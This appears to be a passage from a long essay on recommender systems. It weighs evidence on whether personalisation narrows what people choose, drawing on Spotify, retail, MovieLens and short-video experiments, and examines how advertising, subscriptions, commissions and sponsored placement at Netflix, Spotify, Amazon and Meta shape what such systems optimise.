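Advertising can also discourage trials because a short-run drop in clicks reduces revenue. In the example with two equal groups, a test that ended right after the twenty trials would show clicks down by a sixth, from 12 to 10 per person. An operator that earns money from attention might stop experimenting at that point. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no gain, or even a loss, in engagement and miss the long-term benefits.

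They worked on one of the largest short-video platforms, and Cristos Goodrow, who had championed watch time at YouTube, was a co-author. They say ordinary tests miss the benefits partly because both groups choose from the same videos. When the exploring group turns an unknown video into a success, the other group gets to see it too, and the difference between them shrinks. The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users, and reserved some slots for new and little-watched videos in only one half. Over three months, the half with reserved slots had about 50% more videos that went on to collect at least 10,000 positive responses.

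Users seem to benefit from a larger choice of good videos. When Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some people, fewer of them had a satisfying visit each day, judging by predicted survey answers, and the loss grew over four weeks. In another test, they applied a form of Thompson sampling to the ranking. Over six weeks, the number of people with satisfying visits rose, and users responded positively to 1.25% more topics.

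Google and Meta both depend mainly on advertising, and both found reasons to explore. An operator that wants people to keep coming back for years loses money if they tire of a narrow feed, whoever pays for it. Relying on advertising therefore doesn't require a company to keep people in their existing roles, and the pressure against exploration comes mostly from judging results too soon. But a company that explores for commercial reasons still decides which discoveries count as successes. If a trial reveals that the cook can't stop watching celebrity quarrels, an operator that counts only viewing time will consider it as successful as a trial that leads her to astronomy.

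### When people want the role

Many people like the roles that a system gives them. A football fan who opens an app after work probably wants football. He may have followed the same club since childhood, and he may keep up with his brother by talking about it. Every trial video interrupts him. An engineer may worry that the fan has too few interests, but the fan never asked anyone to fix that. André and colleagues recognise that recommendations save people effort and spare them difficult comparisons.

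People also seem to recognise themselves in the interests that systems infer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Meta that lets Instagram users see and edit a list of their inferred interests. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate.

This figure is evidence against the idea that systems assign people roles that have little to do with them. It doesn't address the complaint about missing tastes, because a list containing only "cooking" would be accurate for the cook but would still leave out astronomy. An accurate interest can also be unwelcome. André and colleagues give the example of a recovering smoker whose history of buying cigarettes leads a system to keep reminding her of them, which works against her reflective preference to quit.

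Some people dislike being predictable even when the prediction suits them. In an experiment that André and colleagues describe, participants who believed a computer program could predict their choices picked options they liked less, apparently to assert their independence. When participants heard the program would measure how consistent their choices were, they stayed with their favourites.

Letting people edit their roles addresses several of these objections. In Meta's system, users can remove an interest or add a new one, and their edits override whatever the software infers later. If someone adds painting, the system immediately searches for suitable videos, even if she has no history of watching them, and raises them in the ranking until it has learned from her responses. In an experiment that removed parts of the system one after another, removing this dedicated search cut same-day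 delivery of newly added interests by 13.7 percentage points.

Letting people steer their feeds by conversation may help those who don't know what to add, but the measured gains are small. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) reports a test lasting several months in which such a system raised consumption of new interests by 0.16%. Suggested buttons alone produced no gain. Controls like these depend on users having some idea of what they want, so they are better suited to tastes the system has missed than to tastes users haven't yet developed.

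### Judging a change by the tastes it produced

Suppose a year of recommendations could make the cook either a more devoted cook or an enthusiastic astronomer. One might judge which would be better for her by asking how much she would value each of these two possible years afterwards. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | A year of cooking | A year of astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the tastes cooking would give her | 8 | 5 |
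| Judged by the tastes astronomy would give her | 4 | 9 |

Whichever year she gets, she will be glad of it and think the other would have been worse. Astronomy scores 9 and the other year scores 8, but the scores come from different sets of tastes, like marks from two teachers with different standards. We can't conclude that astronomy is better without some reason to think that a 9 from one set of tastes is worth more than an 8 from the other.

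Judging a change in her tastes by the tastes she ends up with would mean approving any change that was thorough enough, even if a feed had taught her to love slot machines. Her earlier tastes are also a poor standard, because they would rule out much of education, including the lessons in literature that Hayek defended. Leaving her in her present role isn't neutral either, since a year of cooking videos may change her as much as a year of astronomy.

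The difficulty is smaller when a person has a wish about her own tastes that lasts through the change. Before she quits, the smoker wants to lose her craving, and afterwards she is glad it is gone, so quitting is an improvement by both her old and her new preferences. If the cook had always wanted to understand science, astronomy would be the better choice for the same reason. But she may have had no such wish, and a year of recommendations could also change which tastes she wants to have.

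Another approach is to ask how the change came about. André and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give people any pleasant experience they wanted. Most people would refuse to give up their ordinary lives for it, which suggests that they care about where their satisfaction comes from, as well as how much of it they have. So a new taste seems more like the user's own if she would still endorse it after learning why the system showed her those videos, and if she had real chances along the way to choose something else.

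A long break from the service would also provide some evidence. If she still goes out stargazing after two months without the feed, her interest doesn't depend on constant prompting. The test is imperfect because some worthwhile tastes need upkeep, and a person who stops practising the violin may also lose interest in it. An operator could avoid some of the problem by asking people in advance how much unfamiliar material they want to see. The cook could then agree to see something unfamiliar on one visit in ten without knowing what she would come to enjoy.

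## Evidence on whether recommendations narrow what people choose

Simulations can show how a recommender system might fix people in roles, but researchers need records of what people played, watched and bought to tell whether their choices narrow. The writer Eli Pariser called the danger a "filter bubble", in which personalisation cuts people off from a variety of views or content. Researchers have looked for filter bubbles on a music service, a shopping site, a film site and short-video feeds. Their results seem to contradict one another, partly because the studies measure different things.

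### Measuring variety

Narrowing can mean that each person chooses from a smaller range, that different people's choices become more alike, or that sales concentrate on fewer items. Any of these can happen without the others.

A common measure of one person's variety is Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(*s*₁ ln *s*₁ + *s*₂ ln *s*₂ + …)

Each *s* is the share of the person's listening, viewing or buying that falls in one category, and ln is the natural logarithm. Someone who stays in one category scores 0. An even split between two categories scores 0.69, and one between four scores 1.39. Researchers often measure concentration across items with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally well and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales.

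*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. Four people each play a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender system then leads all four to play both A and B. If each item has its own category, the measures change as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each person's choices | 0 | 0.69 |
| Overlap between any two people | 0% | 100% |
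| Gini coefficient across the four items | 0 | 0.5 |

Each user now plays a wider variety of items, but total plays are concentrated on fewer of them. All four users could truthfully say the system introduced them to something new, even though the makers of C and D lost their whole audience.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) combine two of the measures, defining the filter bubble as the ratio of variety between people to variety within each person's choices. By that definition, there is no longer a bubble in the example, because the four people no longer differ. In their simulations, recommendations based on past consumption weakened the bubble only by moving everyone towards the same blockbusters, which few critics would consider a solution.

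### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spotify, analysed a randomised experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, the app's home screen showed them a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". For one group, software chose the ten based on each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country.

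Personalisation increased the share of people who played at least one podcast to 6.5%, compared with 4.8% in the other group. Those who listened made less varied choices, with average entropy 11.5% lower. Because the personalised shelf also changed who listened, its effect was estimated separately for people who would have played a podcast with either shelf, and the fall was similar, at 11.3%. Although each person's choices narrowed, listeners became less alike and plays spread more evenly, roughly the reverse of the four-person example. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for the top 1,000 podcasts.

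The result changes when all users are counted, including those who played nothing and so had an entropy of zero. Average entropy across all users rose by 21%, simply because more of them listened. The personalised shelf introduced podcasts to people who would otherwise have ignored them.

The figures also depend on how many category tags each podcast has, because Holtz and colleagues split each play evenly among a podcast's tags. One play of *World's Best Parents*, which had four tags, has an entropy of 1.39, compared with 0 for a podcast with one tag. Listeners shown the popular shelf played about 1.6 podcasts on average. Their average entropy was 0.62, but it could have been at most about 0.42 if every podcast had only one tag. Some of the fall in entropy under personalisation may mean only that people picked podcasts with fewer tags. The researchers couldn't rule this out, though they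 argue that fewer tags probably indicate a narrower range of subjects.

The shelf seems to have influenced choices elsewhere in the app. Among people who reached podcasts through search or their own library, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalised group. But the differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which suggests that the shelf affected people's choices while it was there but didn't give them lasting new tastes. The later weeks aren't very informative, because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May.

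The experiment also had no real feedback loop, because Spotify never updated the ten recommendations and hid the shelf as soon as a person played or followed a podcast. The experiment is good evidence that personalised recommendations can cause narrower choices than popular ones do, but it provides little evidence of how years of retraining the recommender affect a listener.

### Shopping with and without recommendations

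Both groups of Spotify subscribers received recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have chosen without any. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a randomised experiment in which some users saw none. It took place on the Canadian website of a large retailer, which earned its money from shoppers, and covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products over two weeks in August 2013. Some users saw a panel of products also bought by people who bought the item on the page. Others saw products also viewed by people who viewed the item, and the rest saw no panel.

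Both recommendation panels made sales more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, the best-selling type of product accounted for 5.6% of purchases, compared with 2.2% without recommendations, and the top five types accounted for 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. The Gini coefficient, a measure of concentration, rose in 15 of the site's 16 departments, but the increase was statistically significant in only seven.

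Individual shoppers showed no consistent change in variety. This is weak evidence that recommendations had no effect on them, because only about 1.5% of users bought anything, and those who did bought an average of 2.5 items.

The results for film buyers resembled the four-person example. Individually, buyers chose from a wider range of genres when they saw recommendations, but many moved toward the same genres, so sales as a whole became more concentrated. With the purchase-based panel, comedy was the leading genre, with a market share 11 percentage points larger than that of action, the leading genre without recommendations. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) had shown that this could happen, using a model in which recommendations push each person to new products but often push everyone to the same ones. Such a system has little data on items that few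 people have bought, so those items rarely appear in the panel.

Lee and Hosanagar found that unpopular products sold more with recommendations than without, so a small producer might welcome the system. But popular products gained more, which reduced the unpopular products' market share.

Recommendations increased concentration in the retail experiment, but personalisation reduced it in the podcast experiment. The comparison groups probably explain part of this apparent conflict. The podcast comparison group saw a list of hits, which concentrates listening heavily, so almost any personalised list would spread it out more. Shoppers without a recommendation panel had no such list pushing them towards the same products. Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in the software, setting and measures. They cite a third field experiment, on a news site, where personalisation made each reader's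 choices less varied, including in parts of the site that weren't personalised.

### What people choose without the software

People's choices can also narrow without a recommender system. Someone who samples widely for a month and then settles on crime dramas has learned what they like, but a study that compares only the beginning with the end might wrongly attribute the change to the recommender system.

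In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Nguyen and his colleagues looked for this narrowing on MovieLens, a film site that researchers run without advertising. They followed users over their time on the site, dividing each person's film ratings into blocks of ten and using descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in a block were. They excluded the first 15 ratings, which MovieLens had prompted, and those from the next three months, when people might be entering films they had seen before joining. They compared users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who never did.

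Both groups watched a narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for those who followed recommendations. People chose whether to follow them, and those who did may have been more curious to begin with, so the difference doesn't prove that recommendations help. The narrowing among people who ignored recommendations is more informative, because it suggests that tastes can narrow even when people don't follow them. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* reproduces both findings in a simulation, where recommendations widen each person's choices but make people more alike.

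Evidence from Spotify suggests the opposite. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined the July 2019 listening records of more than 100 million people, focusing on paying subscribers, in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. They represented each song as a list of 40 numbers, based on which songs people put together in playlists, and measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how different the songs are, so two Beatles songs count as less varied than a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

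The vast majority of subscribers picked more varied music for themselves than the service picked for them. Subscribers whose listening became more varied over a year tended to rely less on the service's choices and more on their own collections and playlists.

None of this was randomised, so the recommendations may not have caused the narrower listening. A person who starts a radio station from one song usually wants similar songs, and may go to their own library when they want a change. The "algorithmic" category also included playlists compiled by human editors. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of listeners on the music service Deezer, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations may play opposite roles, and that the link between recommendations and variety depends on the user. An average across all subscribers may therefore describe few of them well.

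Differences between listeners in the variety of their listening were fairly stable. The correlation between Spotify subscribers' variety in July 2018 and their variety a year later was 0.56, compared with 0.72 for two consecutive months. This could be because variety is a lasting trait of the listener or because the service kept making similar kinds of recommendations to each person, and the records can't distinguish between these explanations.

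Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised test on 540,000 users of Spotify's free, ad-supported version. For one week they changed the order of songs in playlists devoted to particular decades. Ordering songs by closeness to a listener's taste instead of by popularity raised plays by 10% among people with wide tastes and by 26% among people with narrow ones. The researchers measured plays and skips, not whether anyone's taste narrowed. But an engineer who judged the change by that week's plays would see the largest gain from close matching among listeners whose tastes were already narrow.

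Variety may benefit a streaming service in the long run. Among people who listened equally often, those with wide tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify within a year. Free users with wide tastes were up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety causes people to stay, a service that depends on subscriptions has a financial reason to encourage it. Another possible explanation is that keen music lovers both listen widely and pay for music.

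### Newer tests with unfamiliar topics

In the most recent experiments, a system deliberately offers people something outside their usual range. The trial on Facebook Watch showed that an operator can find some undiscovered tastes this way. Several newer tests use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to guess those tastes.

*LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) explains why ordinary exploration may not go far enough. A system usually learns which new topics to try from users' past moves between topics, which its own recommendations helped to produce. If it has often offered gardening to people who watch cooking, but never astronomy, its records will show many of them moving to gardening and none to astronomy. A language model is trained on a much wider body of material, so it can suggest connections missing from the service's records.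 It may also bring stereotypes about what people who watch cooking like, replacing one bias with another.

In these tests, the language model received two topics from a person's history and proposed a topic absent from it. The tests ran on a short-video service with billions of users, and the resulting recommendations were newer to users and of better quality than those from the service's existing systems. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports the same kind of improvement after adjusting the model's suggestions to users' responses. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports increases in novelty, variety and measures of user satisfaction in live tests on a service of the same size.

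These results deserve more weight than the older ones on whether the system itself narrowed people's viewing, because researchers compared the new software with the software already in use. The gains suggest that some of the narrowness came from what the system had been offering, since users who didn't want anything new would have scrolled past it.

The rest of a recommender system can limit how often users see suggestions outside their existing interests. In the newest test, *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model described each user's existing interests and proposed some new ones. Videos found through the new interests appeared on users' screens 41% less often than videos found through the existing ones, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they did appear. Together, these figures imply that videos found through the new interests got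 about a third fewer views in total.

The researchers conclude that the ranking models have difficulty recommending new material. That is plausible, since a model trained on past behaviour has less relevant data when the topic is new. But the ranking may also have shown only the most promising of the unfamiliar videos. If it had shown as many unfamiliar videos as familiar ones, the weaker candidates would have lowered the success rate. The 13.6% advantage therefore doesn't show how much more exploration users would have enjoyed.

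Exploration can also be meant to help videos instead of viewers. Su and colleagues call this "item exploration", as distinct from user exploration, and the Google experiment that reserved slots for new and little-watched videos is an example. In the group with reserved slots, more than twice as many videos collected 100 positive responses within a week as in the control group. The gap kept widening because creators who benefited from the slots made more videos that found an audience. This is strong evidence that a system's design affects how many videos succeed. It doesn't show that any one viewer's range became wider, since a football fan might get football videos from more creators.

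Watching a video on an unfamiliar topic also doesn't show that the viewer has formed a lasting interest in it. The effects on Spotify faded, which is a reason not to assume that such interest lasts.

### Whether the payer makes a difference

The main studies differ in who pays for the service as well as in what they measured.

| Setting | Who pays | Randomised | Length | What researchers measured |
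|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify podcasts | Subscribers | Yes | 2 weeks | Variety and concentration |
| Spotify listening records | Subscribers | No | 4 weeks, repeated over a year | Variety of songs |
| Spotify song order | Advertisers | Yes | 1 week | Plays and skips |
| Retail site | Shoppers | Yes | 2 weeks | Variety and concentration |
| MovieLens | Research project | No | Each user's history | Variety of films |
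| Google's short videos | Mainly advertisers | Yes | Up to 3 months | Videos that found an audience |

The clearest experimental evidence that personalisation narrows individual choices comes from subscribers, and MovieLens users' choices also narrowed on a site with no advertisements. Narrowing can therefore happen without advertising. It could still be worse with advertising, but the two studies of ad-funded services in the table didn't measure the variety of each person's choices.

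None of these studies compares ad-funded and subscription versions of the same recommender system. Anderson and colleagues came closest by comparing Spotify's free and paying users. Paying users chose a much wider range of music for themselves, which the researchers attribute to the free version's limits on skipping and choosing particular songs. Their results suggest another reason, which is that free users with wide tastes are more likely to start paying. The remaining free users would then have narrower tastes even if the two versions were identical. Also, the main difference was in the music people chose themselves, whereas an effect of advertising on the recommender system should appear in the music it chose for them.

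Spotify could remove the second problem by giving paid accounts to randomly chosen free users. That would show how a subscription changes what people listen to, but both groups would still use software from a company that earns money from advertisers and subscribers.

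## Subscriptions, commissions and sponsored placement

Without a direct comparison of ad-funded and subscription versions of the same recommender system, the closest substitute is to examine what engineers try to maximise at companies with other sources of income. Netflix relies on monthly fees, Spotify on fees and some advertising, and Amazon's shop on margins, commissions and payments from sellers for prominent placement. Public broadcasters such as the BBC rely on neither advertising nor sales.

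### Netflix and the extra hour

In Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive services, a firm that charges a flat price has no reason to keep people on its service longer. Netflix's engineers still came to care a great deal about viewing time, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain why in *The Netflix Recommender System*. All of Netflix's revenue then came from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel, so the company reasoned that raising revenue was much the same as raising the value members got from the service. The obvious test of a new algorithm was whether more members stayed.

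It is hard to test whether a change to Netflix's recommender system improves retention. Only a few percent of members left each month, many because a payment had failed, and few changes to the system made a visible difference. If half the members in an experiment stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points, because chance alone often produces a gap of that size in smaller groups. Viewing time responds more readily, and Netflix found that changes that raised it also tended to raise retention. Its engineers therefore tried to raise both, in tests that ran for two to six months.

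An extra hour of viewing earned Netflix nothing directly, but the company treated it as a sign that the member would renew. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mostly because it had fewer departing members to replace. The estimate is Netflix's own, and their article doesn't show how they reached it.

They also admit that hours are a flawed measure. A series with 60 episodes gets far more credit than a film, even if the film was the better recommendation. Counting the titles people start has the opposite fault. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix now tries to correct for such problems in a new ranking model built on a large language model. It warns that training on raw viewing records could make the system favour binge-watching over discovery.

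Their remedy is to give some past choices more weight than others during training. Separate models estimate which kinds of viewing tend to precede good long-term outcomes, such as members returning or exploring more of the catalogue. In an invented example, a first documentary that brings a member back the next week might count twice, while the sixth episode of an all-night session counts half. Netflix tried the new model on about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, and its main measure rose by 0.006%. No single member would notice so small a gain, but Netflix has enough members for it to be statistically significant.

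Li and colleagues also use the weights to balance films, series, games, live events and podcasts, partly to meet Netflix's business objectives. A subscriber who wants only films may therefore see a game because Netflix wants more people to play its games. The game's position reflects the company's interests as well as the subscriber's, even though no advertiser has paid for it.

In July 2026, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* told investors that "not all hours are equal". Live events, for example, were expected to take just over 5% of the year's content spending and bring about 1% of viewing, but they accounted for six of the ten best days for new sign-ups in the past five years. Netflix also announced that it would publish its detailed viewing report once a year instead of twice. Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings* was sceptical, noting that the company had repeatedly stressed engagement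 before calling it nuanced. Viewing had grown by only 2%, so Netflix had a motive to play down viewing hours. But its engineers had made a similar point about hours in 2015, when growth was not a problem.

Subscriptions create a different incentive. The most profitable subscriber is one who pays but never watches, so an operator can gain by making it hard for such people to cancel, whatever it recommends. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) claims that it had signed people up for its Prime subscription without proper consent and obstructed cancellation.

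### What Netflix's advertising plan changes

Reed Hastings, then Netflix's chief executive, promised in 2015 that the service would carry no advertising, but in 2022 it introduced a cheaper plan with ads. The marketing researchers Proserpio and Wilbur cite this reversal, along with similar ones at Google and Amazon, as evidence that successful platforms tend to end up selling ads. If they are right, a subscription service's current incentives may not predict its later ones.

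Advertising is still a small part of Netflix's revenue. In *Netflix ad revenue forecast drops to $2.7B as partner integrations slip*, Rijo (2026) reports an October forecast of $2.7 billion in ad revenue for 2026, about 5% of the $51.1 billion total. S&P Global (2026) estimates that 113.2 million subscribers, roughly a third of all subscribers, had the ad plan at the end of 2025.

These figures can be used to make a rough estimate of the ad revenue from an extra hour of viewing. If the number of subscribers on the ad plan hasn't changed, each brings in about $24 a year from ads. Netflix's members watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of about 600 hours for each of its roughly 325 million subscriptions. If people on the ad plan watch as much as everyone else, an hour of their viewing earns about 4 cents. At a hypothetical fee of $8 a month, persuading someone to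 stay for one more month is worth as much as 200 extra hours of viewing on the ad plan. Netflix now has a direct reason to want more viewing, but renewals still matter far more to its revenue.

The plan has more clearly changed Netflix's relationship with advertisers, who can now target members who may be shopping for particular things, such as luxury vehicles or travel packages. PPC Land's *Netflix ad revenue tracks to 3b as stock drops* reports that in May 2026 advertisers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also became able to use Amazon's shopping data to choose who sees their ads on Netflix. Netflix can now make money from knowing whether a member wants a car, which it once had no reason to know.

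Li and colleagues list a member's plan among the inputs their model can use, so the model could learn to recommend different titles to people on the ad plan. That could be harmless, since members with and without ads may have different tastes, and nothing in the published account indicates that Netflix favours titles that carry more ads.

### Spotify and Discovery Mode

Spotify earned about 88% of its €15.7 billion revenue in 2024 from subscribers and the rest from ads. Free and paying listeners share one recommender system. Spotify earns nothing directly when a subscriber plays an extra song, but it can play another ad when a free listener does. Free listeners are also future customers, so keeping them for years can be worth more than filling the next hour with ads.

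Spotify's researchers say they want recommendations to build lasting habits. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes predicting both the chance that a person will briefly try a podcast, album or playlist and how strong a habit might follow. In an invented example, a listener has a 10% chance of trying a comedy podcast and would then play it on 5 later days, and a 6% chance of trying a history podcast and would then play it on 12. The expected number of later days is 0.5 for comedy and 0.72 for history, so the method favors history, while a system based only on the first click would favor comedy. The method suits a business that needs people to return, but it can't distinguish habits people value from habits they would like to break.

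Besides earning money from listeners and advertisers, Spotify takes a commission from record labels and artists for promoting their songs. In 2020 it announced Discovery Mode, which lets them choose songs for it to promote. The songs become more likely to appear in some personalised settings, such as radio stations and the music that plays automatically after an album ends. The rights holder pays nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the songs' streams in those settings. Spotify says that it doesn't guarantee plays and that it will recommend a song less if listeners don't respond to it.

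Suppose two songs each get 1,000 streams in these settings, and each stream earns 1 unit of royalties. The table shows what happens if one song is in Discovery Mode and takes 500 streams from the other, which isn't.

| | Song A earns | Song B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither joins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only A joins | 1,050 | 500 |
| Both join | 700 | 700 |

Each rights holder does better by joining, whatever the other does. If both join, neither song gains listeners, and Spotify keeps 30% of the royalties. Two members of the US Congress raised this concern in 2021, asking Spotify whether the programme would start a "race to the bottom". The example assumes that the songs compete for a fixed amount of listening. A little-known musician who finds new fans through Discovery Mode may gain, especially if those fans' later plays earn the full royalty.

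Listeners are worse off if Spotify plays a discounted song in place of one they would have preferred. The company tells users in general terms that commercial considerations may influence recommendations, but it doesn't label the discounted songs. In November 2025 a subscriber sued, alleging that the programme was a modern form of payola, the old practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. Spotify rejected the claim. A monthly fee doesn't prevent an operator from selling influence over what its subscribers hear, whatever the courts decide.

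### Amazon and the price of prominence

Amazon takes an average commission of about 15% on other sellers' goods. Sellers also pay Amazon for sponsored placement. Proserpio and Wilbur put its advertising revenue at $56 billion in 2024, about 9% of its total sales. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, once called advertising the price a company pays for having an unremarkable product, but later said he had changed his mind.

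Amazon's engineers have said that its best-known recommendations work by finding products that people buy together more often than chance would predict. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had adjusted its search system to favour more profitable items. Amazon denied adding profitability to its ranking criteria.

The invented figures below, for a shopper looking for a kettle, show why the criteria matter. Each seller pays a 15% commission. The maker of kettle C also pays $2 per click for sponsored placement, and 20% of shoppers click.

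| Kettle | Price | Chance of purchase | Expected commission | Expected ad fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 10% | $0.60 | – | $0.60 |
| B | $60 | 8% | $0.72 | – | $0.72 |
| C | $40 | 6% | $0.36 | $0.40 | $0.76 |

An operator that ranked products only by how likely shoppers are to buy them would put A first. One that maximised commission would choose B, which costs 50% more than A. Sponsored placement would put C first, even though it is the product shoppers are least likely to want. An operator that thinks ahead might still choose A, since disappointed customers shop elsewhere.

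The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it filled its search results with paid ads and knowingly let in irrelevant ones because they were so profitable. According to the complaint, Bezos told executives to accept more "defects", the company's word for such ads. The plaintiffs also accuse Amazon of favouring its own products, and argue that shoppers put up with worse results because it faces too little competition. Amazon denies breaking the law and says its practices benefit shoppers and sellers. The judge scheduled the trial for February 2027.

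The European Commission objected that Amazon favoured its own retail business, and sellers who used its delivery service, when it chose the offer behind the main "buy" button. In 2022 Amazon promised to treat sellers equally and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first. This case involved no advertising. An operator that sells its own goods has a reason to favour them in the list even if nobody pays for a position.

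Sponsored placement can cost shoppers money even when every ad is relevant. *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2024) models a platform that knows better than shoppers which product would suit them. It shows each shopper one sponsored product, from the best-matched seller among those who have paid. Shoppers learn to trust the placement, and because looking further takes effort, they consider only that seller. They therefore never consider a seller who refuses to pay.

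In the model's equilibrium all sellers pay, so shoppers see the right product. The harm comes from weaker competition, because each seller faces only the people who like its products best and has little need to undercut anyone. The platform takes most of the gain in fees. If it also listed every seller's prices for free, prices would fall on the site and elsewhere, but so would the platform's fees. The platform therefore has a reason to keep its unpaid results less informative than they could be. Real shoppers see many products on a page and can compare them, so the model probably overstates the platform's control.

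### How ads can widen access and lower quality

Netflix, Spotify and many newspapers sell both subscriptions and advertising. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, ask how such a hybrid platform would choose its plans and how much it would spend on content. They find that more profitable advertising widens access and weakens the incentive to improve quality. The argument runs as follows:

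1. Some people value good content highly and others only a little, and the platform can't tell them apart.
2. Without ads, the platform sets a fairly high price and turns away people with little interest.
3. When each viewer also brings in ad money, those people become worth having. The platform lowers its price or adds a cheap plan.
4. Keen customers can take the cheap offer too, so the platform has to charge them less than before.
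5. Better content makes the cheap offer more tempting to them. The platform therefore recovers less of what it spends on quality.

The simplest case in the paper has one item, one ad that bothers nobody, and customers whose interest is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each will pay up to their interest multiplied by the item's quality, and producing quality *q* costs 0.1*q*². The most profitable choices are:

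| Ad income per viewer | Quality | Price | Share of people served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.43 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With no ads, the least interested customer has an interest of 0.5. One more unit of quality lets the platform raise its price by 0.5, and half the population pays, so the improvement brings in 0.25 per person. With ad income of 0.3, the least interested customer has an interest of 0.37. The same improvement then lets the platform raise its price by only 0.37, and 63% of people pay, so it brings in about 0.23 per person.

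The collapse in the last row comes from the model's simplified assumptions, since in practice nobody would visit a service with worthless content. Under other assumptions, quality falls gradually. Ichihashi and colleagues show in an extension that quality can even rise with ad income if better content attracts more attention and makes the ads beside it more valuable.

They also find that the platform can profit from annoying people. If two ads bring in the same money, it prefers to show the more irritating one to customers on the cheap plan, because this discourages keener customers from choosing that plan. A law limiting the volume of streaming ads, like one California has passed, would then raise the incentive to invest in quality. Still, wider access has value, and users as a group can be better off than under a pure subscription. In one of the paper's examples, they are worse off when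 each ad earns little and better off when each ad earns more.

Choi and Jeon (2022), in *Platform Design Biases in Ad-Funded Two-Sided Markets*, reach the opposite conclusion about hybrids. They consider changes that help users and hurt advertisers, or the reverse. Suppose a change is worth $1 to each user and costs advertisers $1.20 per user, and the platform collects 70% of advertisers' gains. The platform loses 84 cents per user in ad income but can raise its fee by $1, so it makes the change, favouring users even though the two sides together lose 20 cents per user.

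If the platform's price is stuck at zero, the platform loses the 84 cents and can't charge for the improvement, so it will refuse the change unless it attracts enough new users. But it will accept a change that costs each user $1 and brings advertisers only 50 cents, because it keeps 35 of those cents. Choi and Jeon find that strong competition can reverse this bias, since users may leave for a rival.

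Both papers conclude that a free service tends to neglect its users. They differ on hybrids because Choi and Jeon assume that all users value the service's quality equally, so their platform runs no risk of a cheap plan drawing customers away from an expensive one. Real hybrids offer several plans, which favours the newer model, but that model has only one platform and so leaves out competition. Neither paper measures how large these effects are. Both also concern the quality of a service in general, and a better recommender system is only one way to improve it.

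### Meta's paid option in Europe

Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union in November 2023, for €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on phones. Users who didn't pay had to consent to personalised ads. A year later, Meta cut the prices to €5.99 and €7.99. It also added a free version with ads that were less personalised, some of which users couldn't skip immediately.

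The European Commission objected to the original choice under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the conduct of the largest platforms. If people refuse to let Meta combine their data, the law requires it to offer them an equivalent service that uses less of it. The Commission decided that a paid subscription didn't meet this requirement, and in April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for the months before the free alternative appeared. Meta contested the decision. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give users a clearer choice from January 2026, between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data. The Commission said it would then seek evidence on how many people used the new option and what effect it had.

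Take-up of the paid version has reportedly been well below 1%, compared with about 17% in the simulation of Facebook that offered a choice between ads and a fee. Many people refuse on principle to pay for something that used to be free, and others may have clicked whatever got them back to their friends' posts fastest, so the gap doesn't show that Europeans like ads.

The dispute also provides little evidence about recommendations, because paying removes the ads but Meta hasn't offered subscribers a feed built around different goals. Because so few people subscribe, Meta would have little reason to write a separate ranking formula for them. Subscriptions could change what engineers aim for only if they paid for a substantial part of the service.

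### Recommendations without advertisers or sales

The licence fee frees the BBC from relying on advertisers in Britain, but its engineers still need a metric to optimise, and the ones they have are clicks and viewing time. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that public broadcasters in Europe were struggling to turn their values into measures that a recommender system could use, and often used engagement instead.

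Managers of broadcasters funded by a compulsory fee also have a political reason to want popular recommendations, because the fee is hard to defend if few people use the service.

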